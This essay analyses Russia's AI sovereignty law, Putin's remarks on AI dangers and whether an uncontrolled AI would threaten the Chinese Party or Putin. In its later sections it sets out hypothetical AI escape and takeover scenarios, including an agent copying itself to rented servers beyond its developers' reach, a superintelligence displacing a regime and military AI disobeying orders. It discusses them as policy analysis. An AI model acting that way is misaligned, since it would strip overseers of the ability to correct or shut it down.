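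The law takes account of this weakness. The requirements that the law firms list for a sovereign model cover its owner, training and data centres but do not include Russian chips, so a company could presumably train one on smuggled Nvidia hardware. The national category lets developers build on Chinese models. Developers of both kinds of model may train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely available online, and they can get access to state data. Systems in operation by 1 March 2027 that keep their data in Russia are exempt until September 2032 from any requirement to use only Russian models. This long delay suggests that the government is not in a panic about foreign AI.

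Political control of the models' output explains the values test far better than industrial policy does. Such a test could serve as a trade barrier if it kept foreign companies out, but the ownership rule already bars them from either status. The values test therefore applies only to companies that have already proved they are Russian. Those companies must spend time on the test and give access to their models, and the test does nothing to increase the supply of chips.

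Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, linked the two aims when he said that requiring conformity with Russian law and values was meant "to give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critically important fields, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Officials who buy software for a ministry might prefer a model that has passed an official check, but a check of accuracy or resistance to hacking could have served that purpose without a list of values that includes patriotism.

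Excluding owners with a second passport also fits poorly with industrial policy, because Russia has lost many specialists since 2022 and the rule keeps out founders the industry could use. The rule makes sense if officials worry that another government could put pressure on these owners.

Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* goes much further and describes the law as turning AI into an "automated ideological censor". The group advocates for a country at war with Russia, and it overstates some of the law's terms. For example, it writes that the Russian state must own most of a company behind a sovereign model, but private Russian citizens may own one too. More usefully, the paper reports that in tests GigaChat and YandexGPT avoided questions about the status of Crimea and the killings in Bucha by changing the subject or giving neutral answers, though it does not say who ran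 the tests. The companies were evidently cautious before the law required a test, probably because Russia's existing content rules already applied to them.

The Russian test also has a limited reach. Only developers who want one of the two statuses have to take it, and the law does not forbid anyone to use a foreign model. In China, by contrast, the internet regulator examines a chatbot before the public can use it. Russia's narrower requirement suggests that its officials do not believe stray answers could bring down the government.

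Reliance on Chinese models leaves another gap, because a Russian company that builds on Qwen may also inherit the refusals on Chinese politics that Alibaba trained into it. ČT24 remarks that Chinese values could differ from Russian ones as much as Western values do. Putin told a conference in November 2026 that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. Yet the law allows a company to start from a Chinese model and requires only that the finished product pass the Russian test. A shortage of alternatives seems a likelier explanation for this than trust in Chinese values.

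I think the law is mostly industrial policy, with political control as a condition that the state attaches to the models it pays for and uses itself. That condition could still affect many people. According to Vedomosti, the Digital Economy organisation, where officials and companies discussed the rules, named education and public services as the first places to introduce sovereign and national models. A pupil whose school provides a certified chatbot does not choose which values it was tested for. From March 2027 the government can also extend the list of uses reserved for such models without parliament's approval. The explanatory note mainly refers to state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn their clients that the list may end up longer.

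## Putin on the dangers of AI

Vladimir Putin, who approved Russia's AI strategy and signed its first law on large models, has spoken publicly about AI since 2017. He describes three dangers: Russia might fall behind other countries, foreigners might use AI models to shape what Russians think, and humans might lose control of machines. He repeatedly raises the first two in speeches. He has come closest to describing the third in answers at staged events and in a November 2026 speech about AI agents.

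Most of Putin's remarks on the dangers of AI come from AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference run by Sber, the bank that develops the GigaChat models. Sber benefits from any policy that favours Russian models, so it makes sense that he talks there about dependence on foreign ones.

| Occasion | Threat source | Protected object | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| School lesson, September 2017 | Any country that gains a monopoly on AI | All other countries (implied) | Falling behind |
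| AI Journey, December 2020 | Missing a technological breakthrough; self-learning machines and careless users | Countries; humanity | Falling behind; machines beyond control |
| AI Journey, November 2023 | Biased Western models | Russian culture | Foreign influence |
| Call-in show, December 2023 | Superintelligent AI, with an unknown outcome | Humanity | Machines beyond control |
| AI Journey, November 2025 | Whoever controls foreign AI systems | State, technological and value sovereignty | Foreign influence |
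| Kremlin meeting, April 2026 | Failure to keep pace with change | Russia's sovereignty and existence | Falling behind |
| AI Journey, November 2026 | Foreign suppliers, attackers, unsupervised agents | The state, infrastructure, citizens, business, Russian values | Parts of all three |

### "Ruler of the world"

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The line made headlines abroad, including *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017).

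The rest of the remark is less well known. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he also spoke of "threats that are difficult to predict now" and said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. GantNews also reports that he promised Russia would share its AI with the world if it led in AI, as it shares nuclear technology.

With these additions, the line is closer to a warning about monopoly than to a boast. In this reading, whichever country gets ahead is a danger to all the others. Putin did not explain what the unpredictable threats were, and they could have been anything from lost jobs to runaway machines, so the remark is not evidence that he had loss of control in mind.

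We also depend on journalists for the wording. A reprint of the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains only Putin's opening remarks, which don't mention AI. There he told pupils that some countries had larger populations and better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty, so his fear of falling behind was about technology in general.

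### An AI for president

In December 2020 Putin joined the AI Journey conference by video link. Near the start he asked, "Can machines stage an uprising?", according to the Kremlin text that the American research organisation CNA reprints in *AI in Russia* (2020). He did not answer directly, but said that powerful AI implies machines that teach themselves, accepted that there were risks, and proposed applying the same laws and moral standards that people apply to the internet. He added that how carefully people use AI is up to them, as with nuclear energy.

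That answer places the danger in how people use the machine, but careful use offers little protection against a machine that rebels. Putin soon returned to the subject, saying that machines would control people "to a large extent" but that in the final analysis "people must control these machines". He later explained that he meant people need to learn how to control AI, because nobody can stop progress. Here "control" seems to refer to controlling the machine's behaviour, which he set as a goal without saying how to reach it.

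Putin spoke more vividly about the danger of falling behind. He said that companies and even countries had slept through a technological breakthrough and been "swept off the historical stage overnight". A leader who believes this has a strong reason not to slow AI down for safety, because the delay could itself destroy the state.

At the same conference, a virtual assistant called Afina asked him whether an AI could become president. "I hope not. At any rate, not yet," he replied, according to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020). He said that AI has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience, and that people with special powers over others need all of these. He argued that presidents sometimes make seemingly irrational decisions about pensions or health care because they are deciding for living people.

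A Swiss scientist then compared AI systems to young children who gradually learn more. Putin answered that children cannot be elected president, but said that these ones would grow up. He asked the panel to agree that an AI coming to power was irrelevant for now, and added, "But we shall see."

Although this exchange concerns his own office, Putin treated the question as one about qualifications. He explained why an AI would make a poor president but did not describe one taking the presidency against people's will. His reply about children assumes that an AI would have to win an election.

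The question was also prearranged. German Gref, the head of Sber, told TASS that GPT-3, an American language model, had written it. According to TASS's *Artificial intelligence generates question to Putin regarding AI becoming president*, the organisers had asked for a question that would interest both people and the AI. The model produced three and marked one as a priority, which the organisers chose. They were evidently comfortable with putting a machine-written question to the president about his replacement, which suggests they expected it to entertain the audience.

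### A Western monopoly and an artificial double

Putin's speech at AI Journey in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, was mainly about Western chatbots. AFP's *Putin Says Russia Must Rival 'Dangerous' Western AI* (2023) reports that he said some Western search engines and generative models work in a "very selective, biased way" and sometimes "ignore and cancel" Russian culture. He called foreign dominance of such technology in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", as translated in Daily Sabah's *Putin aims to step up AI to fight 'dangerous' Western monopoly* (2023). Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) notes that he also called Western models "xenophobic" and wanted Russian ones rooted in traditional culture.

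In 2017 Putin had objected to an AI monopoly because it gives one country power over others, but now he objected to the content Russians get from the monopolist's products. This danger doesn't require an AI that acts by itself, since a search engine that leaves out Russian writers would do the same harm as a chatbot that leaves them out.

Three weeks later, on 14 December, Putin held his annual press conference and call-in show. The hosts first played a question from Arina, an eight-year-old girl who had heard at school that robots might replace people and asked whether they would replace her parents and grandparents. Then they showed a video of a man with Putin's face and voice who said he was a student in St Petersburg. He asked whether Putin had many doubles and what he thought about the risks of AI.

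Reuters' *Putin confronts his AI 'double'* (2023) describes Putin as briefly lost for words. In the Kremlin transcript (2023), he replies that he has decided "only one person should look and speak like me. And that person is me." He calls the video his first double and assures Arina that nobody can replace her grandmother.

Putin's reply to his AI-generated double is about imitation. Someone made the video with an AI system that did what its user wanted, so a malicious version would be misuse. Putin joked about the double and did not mention that such a video could be malicious.

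He then gave his most direct answer about machines that might escape human control. He said that nobody can prevent the development of AI, including superintelligence that has feelings and can develop itself, so Russia should try to lead, although "nobody knows the outcome". He wanted the leading developers to agree not to create conditions that could "jeopardise humanity". He compared AI to the atomic bomb, which people began to negotiate over once they understood its danger. He thought a tangible agreement on AI was unlikely until people understood the danger of AI too, but said they should start thinking about one.

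Putin's comparison with nuclear weapons helps to explain why he puts leadership in AI first and limits on it later, but it is weakest for the danger he was discussing. A government negotiating over nuclear weapons still controls them, whereas a government that waits to act until a superintelligent system is an obvious threat may no longer be able to stop it.

These staged remarks are limited evidence. Meduza's *Putin and the people* (2023) describes the show as staged to display Russia's presidency. One of the hosts called the video "very impressive" before playing it, so the programme's staff had chosen it in advance. The joke therefore shows how the Kremlin wanted Putin to look when faced with a copy of himself, and his hesitation may have been real or staged. The broadcast might mean that officials saw little danger in such fakes or wanted viewers to learn that they exist.

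Putin's answer on superintelligence is somewhat better evidence, because a president who wants to look in control gains little by admitting that nobody knows how a technology will turn out. But he was answering a question on television, and none of the strategies or laws he has signed repeats the warning.

### From "worldview sovereignty" to Russia's existence

At AI Journey in December 2024, Putin described strong AI as technology that would "surpass humans in key activities", according to the Kremlin transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (2024). He said that a growing number of experts expected it in the foreseeable future. He urged Russian scientists to be "equal participants in the global race" to build it, and did not present it as a danger.

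He also introduced "worldview sovereignty", meaning roughly that Russians should decide for themselves how they see the world. He argued that people build their own values, history and interests into AI, so a country that wants to determine its future must build its own AI. He said that people set the principles of AI "at least for the time being", which allows for machines one day setting their own, but he did not discuss this further. He proposed an international session in Russia on the future of AI, which he said would help countries respond to risks, and announced an alliance of AI associations from the BRICS group of emerging economies.

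In November 2025 Putin tied AI more firmly to sovereignty, saying Russia could not permit "a critical dependence on systems controlled by others" and calling this a matter of state, technological and "value-based" sovereignty, according to Sputnik's *Russia cannot be dependent on foreign AI networks* (2025). *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports his view that language models can influence the opinions of entire nations.

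The task force was meant to coordinate work on Russian models. KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* explains that the government already had an analytical centre for AI, but the centre lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. The new headquarters would set tasks and check the results, and all key industries were to be using AI products by 2030. The order was a response to slow adoption, and KKMP does not mention any role for the headquarters in stopping dangerous systems.

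At the same conference Putin worried that Russians' own use of AI might harm them, without any foreign involvement. Mail.ru reports that he feared a country with a small group of "superintellectuals" where everyone else became "robots" who only press buttons. He said he had asked one of the creators of Alice, Yandex's assistant, how he would teach his own children to think, and that the man could not answer. In December he told his human rights council that refusing to use AI would mean losing everything Russians hold dear, but that using it thoughtlessly could mean losing "our identity", according to CNews (2025).

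Putin has said that a human must make important decisions. In September 2025, someone asked him whether an AI could set the central bank's interest rate. He answered that a specific person must decide and answer for the decision, because AI is "just an IT tool". He had similarly told Afina five years earlier that an AI may advise the head of state but not replace him. Putin does not use AI in his own work, his spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*.

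Putin's strongest language came at a Kremlin meeting on 10 April 2026. According to *Putin orders major AI project*, he warned that Russia's sovereignty and "very existence" depended on its ability to keep pace with global change. *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that the meeting's main topic was linking AI to national defence, and that Putin wanted Russians to carry out every stage of developing and training their models.

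Putin warned that Russia's existence would be in danger if it had too little AI, not that AI might escape human control. He also said at the meeting that AI agents were "approaching a new level of independence" and learning to plan their actions, but in the reported passage he presented this as a sign of how fast the technology is moving and therefore how fast Russia must move.

Reports differ on when Putin set up the commission that now coordinates AI policy. *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026) says he announced it at the April meeting, while Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* dates the commission to February. It may have been formally created before it began work.

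On 28 May 2026, Putin announced another international AI alliance, which would unite "leading business and scientific minds" from several countries, according to *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). There is no mention in that description of any danger the members would guard against. Like the BRICS alliance, the new alliance seems meant to give Russia partners in developing AI.

### Agents that act without a command

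When Putin returned to AI Journey on 26 November 2026, he recalled his famous claim that the leader in AI would become master of the world, but said the situation had "changed dramatically". In the translation in Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), he said that even the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He added that a country must also reorganise its economy, management and social services so that people and autonomous systems work well together.

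There is a good case for this view, since a model that nobody uses achieves little. It is also convenient for Russia, which is short of advanced chips, because a country without the best model can still hope to do well if owning that model no longer decides the race.

Putin now described two foreign dangers. He said Russia must not get into a situation "we have already experienced", in which someone presses a button and everything stops working, referring to foreign partners who had left and abandoned a Russian enterprise. He called the covert use of software against Russia no less dangerous, and in the same passage warned about models trained on foreign values. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) lists a modest remedy for the second danger, a screen on every smartphone in Russia that would let the owner choose among AI apps, including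 Russian ones.

In the same speech, Putin came closer to describing loss of control than in any other statement of 2026. He said that AI agents "do not ask permission for each next step" and can take it without a command, "outside the zone of human attention and control" (вне зоны внимания и контроля человека). The newspaper Vzglyad (2026) quotes this from the Kremlin's website. He added that robots and driverless vehicles are ceasing to be passive tools in human hands.

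Here контроль probably means supervision, because Putin pairs it with attention. For example, an agent that orders spare parts while its owner sleeps is outside the owner's attention and supervision, but the owner can still cancel the order in the morning and switch the agent off. Putin's own examples were agents that make contracts with each other and pay each other, and he presented their independence as the first of three trends. He welcomed the second trend, machines that act in the physical world, as a way for Russia to make up for its shortage of workers.

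According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, Putin said that AI can multiply people's mistakes and malicious intent, and that as agents become more autonomous it can become "an even more powerful instrument in human hands". He said specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. Life.ru traces the phrase to Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, who said that AI had made it much easier to find flaws in software. Putin wanted to protect the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business.

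Putin's proposed remedies go a little further than his description of the threat. According to RIA Novosti's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026), he asked for rules on which steps an AI agent may not take without human control and participation, and for insurance to cover the developer or service when an agent makes a mistake. He also wanted rules for systems in which one agent gives orders to others. Internet companies, banks and business associations were to agree on proposals and submit them to the government.

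A ban on certain unsupervised actions by AI agents would reduce the chance of serious accidents, whatever their cause. Insurance works only for damage that can be measured and paid for afterwards, which suggests that Putin was thinking more of failed transactions than of disasters. The reported remedies don't include a way to shut down an agent that ignores its limits. Putin also said that trying to block the technology was "simply impossible" and warned against excessive bans. He had made a similar argument in 2023, when he said that nobody could prevent superintelligence.

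### Three frames for a president's speeches

Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, an essay in the journal *Big Data & Society*, examines Putin's public statements about AI. He finds three frames, or recurring ways of presenting the subject:

- AI as a tool for power and domination
- Western AI as a cultural threat
- AI as a guarantee of state efficiency

Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world fits the first frame, and his criticism of Western chatbots fits the second. His December 2024 speech is a good example of the third. He praised a Sber model that was sorting the millions of questions Russians had sent to his call-in show, and the Kremlin said the model helped staff work ten times faster.

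Asmolov's larger argument uses "reflexive control", a Soviet strategic idea that means shaping an opponent's beliefs so that the opponent chooses to do what you want. He argues that when Putin presents AI as a matter of security and survival, Putin encourages other governments to put sovereignty at the centre of global rules. On this view, Putin's speeches are partly an attempt to change how foreigners think.

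The summary of the essay published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, gives no number of speeches and no rules for assigning statements to frames, so the frames are better treated as one scholar's interpretation than as a measurement. They describe most of what Putin says about AI well, but there is no obvious place for his question about a machine uprising or his answer on superintelligence. A reader using the frames would have to skip these or count them as remarks about power. The frames also record a statement's theme but not the speaker's attitude to it, so "ruler of the world" belongs under domination whether Putin meant it as an ambition or a warning.

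Asmolov contrasts security and survival with ethics and rights, but Putin's speeches are more mixed than Asmolov's summary suggests. In 2020 Putin called for AI to follow moral standards that humanity has developed "over millennia" and for citizens' rights to be protected when the state shares data. He may not have meant it, but these statements still belong in a study of what he says. The claim about reflexive control needs different evidence, because the speeches can't show by themselves that Putin aimed them at foreign governments or that any government changed its position because of them. He also has domestic reasons to talk about sovereignty, such as justifying support for Russian companies.

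### The internet shutdowns of 2026

In March 2026 the authorities cut off most mobile internet in Moscow for almost three weeks. They also blocked Telegram, the last Western messaging service still widely used in Russia, and began a campaign against VPNs, which people use to get around blocks. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026) suggests that Putin's alarm about AI was one reason for these measures.

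The argument depends mostly on timing. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and the Moscow shutdown began on 6 March. In the first days of the war, strikes killed as many as 17 senior Iranian officials. The American military reportedly chose many of its targets with Maven, a system that uses AI to combine satellite images, intercepted communications and phone location data. Some Ukrainian sources say this prompted the shutdown. TV Rain and other independent media had already reported that Putin was worried about his safety after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

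The explanation is possible, because a shutdown might deprive an attacker of some location data. But Russia had already been shutting down mobile internet on a smaller scale for months before the war with Iran, and Maven still existed when the shutdown ended on 24 March. Officials may have ended the shutdown because it disrupted shops, the metro and even public toilets.

Global Voices also takes it as evidence that Putin "began to actively speak about AI" in this period. But he had spoken about AI at Sber's conference in 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025, emphasizing Russian technology each time.

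A simpler explanation for the mobile shutdowns is the war in Ukraine, because drones can use mobile networks to navigate and send back pictures. Peskov said only that the reason was "security". According to sources quoted by the news outlet The Bell, a technical branch of the FSB gave operators a map of where to switch off the internet, and officials cited unspecified threats. This is consistent with a fear of drones, assassination or both.

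Censorship and surveillance explain the other restrictions much better than either fear does. Blocking Telegram throughout Russia would do little to hide one man's location, and soldiers fighting in Ukraine opposed the block. Officials also made Russian internet companies detect VPN users and pass on their data. Andrei Zakharov, an investigative journalist, says that the security officials around Putin want to know exactly what Russians think, say and watch online.

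I think the desire to control information drove most of the tightening, though the war and Putin's worries about his safety may have affected the timing and scale of the Moscow shutdown. If the Ukrainian sources are right, this would be a rare case in which AI led Russian officials to protect the president personally. Even then, he would have been afraid of American officers finding him with AI that was doing what they asked.

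## Could an uncontrolled AI count as a threat to the Party or the president?

None of the laws, strategies and speeches described so far presents an AI outside human control as a danger to the Communist Party or to Putin. Several foreigners have argued that it would be one, including Elon Musk, who says he explained this to Chinese leaders in person. Their argument is short and, for a powerful enough AI, hard to refute, but it is much less clear whether anyone in Beijing or Moscow accepts it.

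### The argument step by step

1. The regime puts its own hold on power before everything else it protects.
2. If no human controls an AI system, the regime does not control it either.
3. A capable actor outside the regime's control endangers its rule.
4. Therefore an AI that escapes human control endangers the regime's rule, and the regime should treat it as one of the gravest threats.

The first step, that the regime ranks its own survival first, affects only how much the regime should care. An escaped AI could bring down the Party whatever the Party's priorities were. The first step is also the best documented, at least for China, where doctrine explicitly puts political security first. This makes it easy to overlook that evidence for the ranking does not support the third step.

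The second step is nearly true by definition, provided that "no human" includes the state. Suppose an AI agent at a Shanghai company copies itself to rented servers and its developers cannot delete the copies. The company has lost control of the agent, but the Party still has control because the authorities could order every cloud provider in China to close the accounts or cut the power. The Party would lose control too if copies turned up in countries where Beijing cannot give orders.

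The second step is true of American systems in a less interesting way, because Beijing does not control the models that OpenAI and Anthropic run in the United States and so would lose no control if one escaped. But Washington could no longer restrain the escaped model either, so it could not act on complaints from Chinese diplomats.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is false as a general rule. Toyota and the government of Brazil are capable actors outside the Party's control, and neither endangers it. An escaped AI agent that stole computing power to mine cryptocurrency would cause trouble for many companies without weakening the Party. The step holds only if the AI can take over something the regime depends on, such as its communications or weapons, and acts against the regime's interests. A system far more capable than any human organisation might do both, so the argument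 is much stronger for superintelligence than for an ordinary malfunction.

An uncontrolled AI could end a regime by taking power from its rulers and running the country itself, or by causing a catastrophe that destroyed the whole society, including the government. Musk had the first in mind. Official Chinese warnings about risks to humanity are closer to the second, in which the fall of the Party would be one of many losses.

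### What Musk says he told Chinese leaders

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, visited China for three days at the end of May 2023. On 12 July he described the trip in a live audio discussion on Twitter with members of Congress Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'* (Butts) reports that Musk said he had warned senior leaders that a "digital superintelligence" could usurp the Party's power. He thought the warning "resonated", because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". The Washington Times (2023) quotes him saying China was "definitely interested" in an international framework for regulating AI.

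It isn't certain who heard the warning. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) lists meetings with Qin Gang, then foreign minister, and with the commerce and technology ministers. According to the Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting with Qin, Musk opposed separating American and Chinese supply chains. Reuters reported that he also met Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, which neither Musk nor the government made public.

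Ding would be the most important listener on that list if Musk did warn him. A year later he was one of Xi's three deputies in drafting the Third Plenum decision, which ordered a system to supervise AI safety. But the decision's sentence on AI safety does not mention a danger to the Party, and Ding did not mention one when he later compared AI safety to a car's brakes.

Musk probably did give some such warning, since he was saying similar things in public. It is harder to know how his listeners took it, because officials have good reason to agree politely with a major foreign investor. Musk also had reasons to report a success. He was telling two members of Congress that China would join an international agreement, and in the same conversation he acknowledged "some vested interest in China", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*.

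Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later told a stronger version of the story. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), a repost of a CNBC report, includes his account. Tegmark said Musk told officials that if anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can outsmart humans, the superintelligence would run China instead of the Party. According to Tegmark, this got "a very strong reaction", and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. China's Foreign Ministry was not immediately available to comment, and CNBC also asked Tesla for a response from Musk.

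The dates don't support the suggestion that Musk's warning led to the rules. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before Musk's visit. It issued the final version on 13 July, about six weeks after he left, and that version was looser than the draft. Officials who had just learned that AI might replace them are unlikely to have responded by relaxing the rules, which mainly concern chatbot output. AI was also already on the leadership's agenda. The National Security Commission called for better security governance of AI on 30 May, the day Musk arrived in Beijing.

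Musk's account therefore shows that a foreign businessman made the argument and believed it was well received. It is not an official Chinese statement, and Tegmark's version is a second-hand report of Musk's account.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what Musk said. His essay *The Hopium Wars* distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) quotes him as saying in a speech that year that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species".

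He told CNBC that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because its leaders "want to be in control". He expects Washington and Beijing each to impose safety standards on their own companies to protect themselves. He thinks they would then press the rest of the world to join a moratorium, out of concern that North Korea or somebody else might build AGI.

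The prediction depends on how likely leaders think they are to control an AGI. Suppose Chinese officials thought that a Chinese AGI would obey them with 90 percent probability, and that an American AGI would leave them at Washington's mercy. Racing could then look safer to them than waiting. Tegmark would call the 90 percent a delusion, and he may be right, but officials act on their own estimate. If they are overconfident, the danger he describes to the Party is real, but its leaders will not act on it.

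Some Chinese experts share his concern. In spring 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the AI researcher Zeng Yi joined Tegmark in a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese* sums up the discussion's theme as risks from advanced AI that no country can manage alone. This theme implies that every country is a potential victim, and it is close to Xi's language about common security.

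### The Party's army and its machines

The argument would be easiest to make about weapons. The People's Liberation Army serves the Party rather than the state, under what officials call the Party's "absolute leadership". If an AI system directing troops or missiles stopped obeying orders, the Party would therefore lose control of part of its own army. The third step of the argument would hold in this case even if the system were not superintelligent.

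In a study published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Iida (2020) reviewed the debate among Chinese military writers on "intelligentised" war. These writers expect commanders and AI to make decisions jointly, each compensating for the other's weaknesses, and unmanned weapons to do most of the fighting. People would move back from the front and keep the jobs of deciding strategy and commanding campaigns.

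Some of these writers also expect the battlefield to spread into the minds of national leaders and commanders. An enemy might, for example, feed a leader false reports so that he gives up a position he could have held. This makes the leader a target, but the attacker is a foreign army whose AI is working as intended.

Iida found that these writers mostly hoped for an advantage in future wars. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* describes similar hopes in the Party newspaper *Study Times*, where Shi Haiming, an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, discussed military AI as a strategic opportunity. The navy's newspaper was more balanced, at least in the headline of Zhang Long's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, part of a series that helped sailors understand Xi's call for faster development of "unmanned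 intelligent combat forces".

China's Defence Ministry has warned directly about loss of control. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of a company's AI. In the headline of its statement, the ministry called for human primacy in military AI and for preventing "technological runaway" (失控). Jiang objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. Because a spokesman states his ministry's position, his remarks carry more authority than an academic article. But he was criticising the United States over the ethics of war and the sovereignty of the countries it attacks.

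Keeping a human in command also does not guarantee that the Party stays in command, since the human could be a general plotting against Xi. An AI that reliably carried out only orders the Party leadership had approved might protect the Party from him, because nobody could bribe it or recruit it for a coup. The principle of absolute leadership therefore gives the Party a reason to welcome obedient AI as well as to fear AI that disobeys.

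### Scholars on algorithms and power

Academics have more freedom than spokesmen to follow the argument to its conclusion. Weng Chunlu, whose paper on an AI "Chernobyl" appeared in the journal *China Soft Science* in 2025, is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. A national grant for research on the legal side of national security funded the paper. Weng is junior, but given his subject and institution, one might expect him to warn of a danger to the regime.

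In Weng's worst case, AI escapes human control and society's values, technology and order collapse together. He wants designers to treat this as certain rather than unlikely. He proposes that critical systems have a physical cut-off separate from their software, like a relay that trips an electrical circuit. If an extreme risk appeared in one region, authorities could freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide until they had checked them. Developers would be liable for life. He also borrows an idea from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* science fiction novels and suggests keeping some people completely isolated from AI, so that it could never learn how they think and they could serve as humanity's last "weapon" against it.

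Weng wants to protect human society but doesn't say whether "social order" includes the political order. In his survey of earlier research, under the heading of technology out of control, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AI that improves itself faster than people can manage. Under the same heading, he cites Liu Yanhong, who writes on law, on foreign models such as ChatGPT that could spread hostile ideology and violate China's digital sovereignty. Liu fears AI that escapes Chinese regulation, but Weng doesn't ask what would happen to the Chinese state if AI escaped everyone's control, as Bostrom fears.

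Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, whose study of AI and political security described the failure of editorial gatekeeping, refer to the regime more directly. Both work at a university centre on online risk, where Zhang is an associate professor. They write that deepfakes could inflame grievances, set off mass protests and help bring about a change of regime. In their account, the threat comes from whoever makes the fakes. They don't name the country whose regime could fall, and their examples are fake videos during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan and American voters' fears of foreign interference in elections.

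They also describe how AI could damage political security without any enemy being involved. A model can fit its training data too closely, performing well on past cases but badly on new ones. If officials base a policy on such a model, the policy may fail, and disorder and rumours may follow. Suppose a city used faulty forecasts to ration electricity and cut off the wrong districts in a heatwave. The AI's error would damage political security, but officials could stop using the model the same day.

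Zhang and Xu come closest to loss of control when they discuss the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people discover a technology's harmful effects, it may be so deeply built into society that it is very hard to control. In 2022 they judged that AI's effects on political security were still far from that point. They meant that society might gradually lose control of a technology, not that an AI might resist human control.

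Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* (October 2025) describes a "core contradiction" between the expansion of "algorithmic autonomy" and the control of the political system. Official doctrine places the political system at the core of political security, so of all the sources, this one seems to come closest to linking uncontrolled AI to political security. Zhu adds that AI has become a "decision-making subject" in some settings, such as blocking cyberattacks, and that several AI systems working together may behave in ways nobody predicted.

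But Zhu argues for more AI in security work. He thinks human officials are the weak point, because they receive too much information, their subordinates filter it, and they tend to think alike. He believes algorithms can correct some of this, while review and supervision keep the algorithms in check. He presents autonomy and political control as two goods that institutions must balance, which an official would be unlikely to do if he believed that autonomy threatened the Party's survival.

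### Why a ruler might reject the argument

A government could follow every step of this argument and still not worry, because its leaders might doubt that anyone will build an AI powerful enough to displace them. Specialists disagree on how important AGI is to Beijing. Johnson (2025) argues in *China Brief* that AGI is a critical objective of state planning and traces that goal to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included theory for general AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI decided everything. The Wire China likewise reports no sign of a Chinese AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

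Chinese leaders may spend little time thinking about superintelligence, if Chan is right. Johnson thinks they want it, which would suggest that they expect to benefit. That doesn't help Tegmark's argument much, because it shows interest in AGI but not fear of it.

Leaders might also accept that such an AI is possible but expect to control their own. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on Beijing to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule. "Similar predictions were made about the internet, they all proved to be false," she said. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home. Gallagher gave Musk a similar answer in 2023. He doubted that the warning would slow Chinese leaders down even if they took it seriously, and he thought Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control".

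The internet is a poor guide to whether the Party could control a superintelligence, because it carries what people write and has no aims of its own. Censors controlled it by putting pressure on companies and users, which would not work on a machine that had escaped the control of both. The internet is a much better guide to what leaders believe. Officials were told for years that it would bring them down, and then used it to watch their opponents, so they have reason to discount the next such warning.

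A third possibility is that leaders fear the people who hold AI more than AI itself. The evidence for this in China is good. From 2020 to late 2022, in what Singer and Sheehan call the "Crackdown Era", the Party reasserted its control over technology companies. It evidently applied something like the third step of the argument, since it acted against capable organisations that had become too independent. In an article CSIS translated as *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University treat foreign AI similarly. They argue that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms holds "discursive power", and that a chatbot can carry a rival's ideology more subtly than earlier technologies did. Most of Chen Yixin's six risks also come from people and states.

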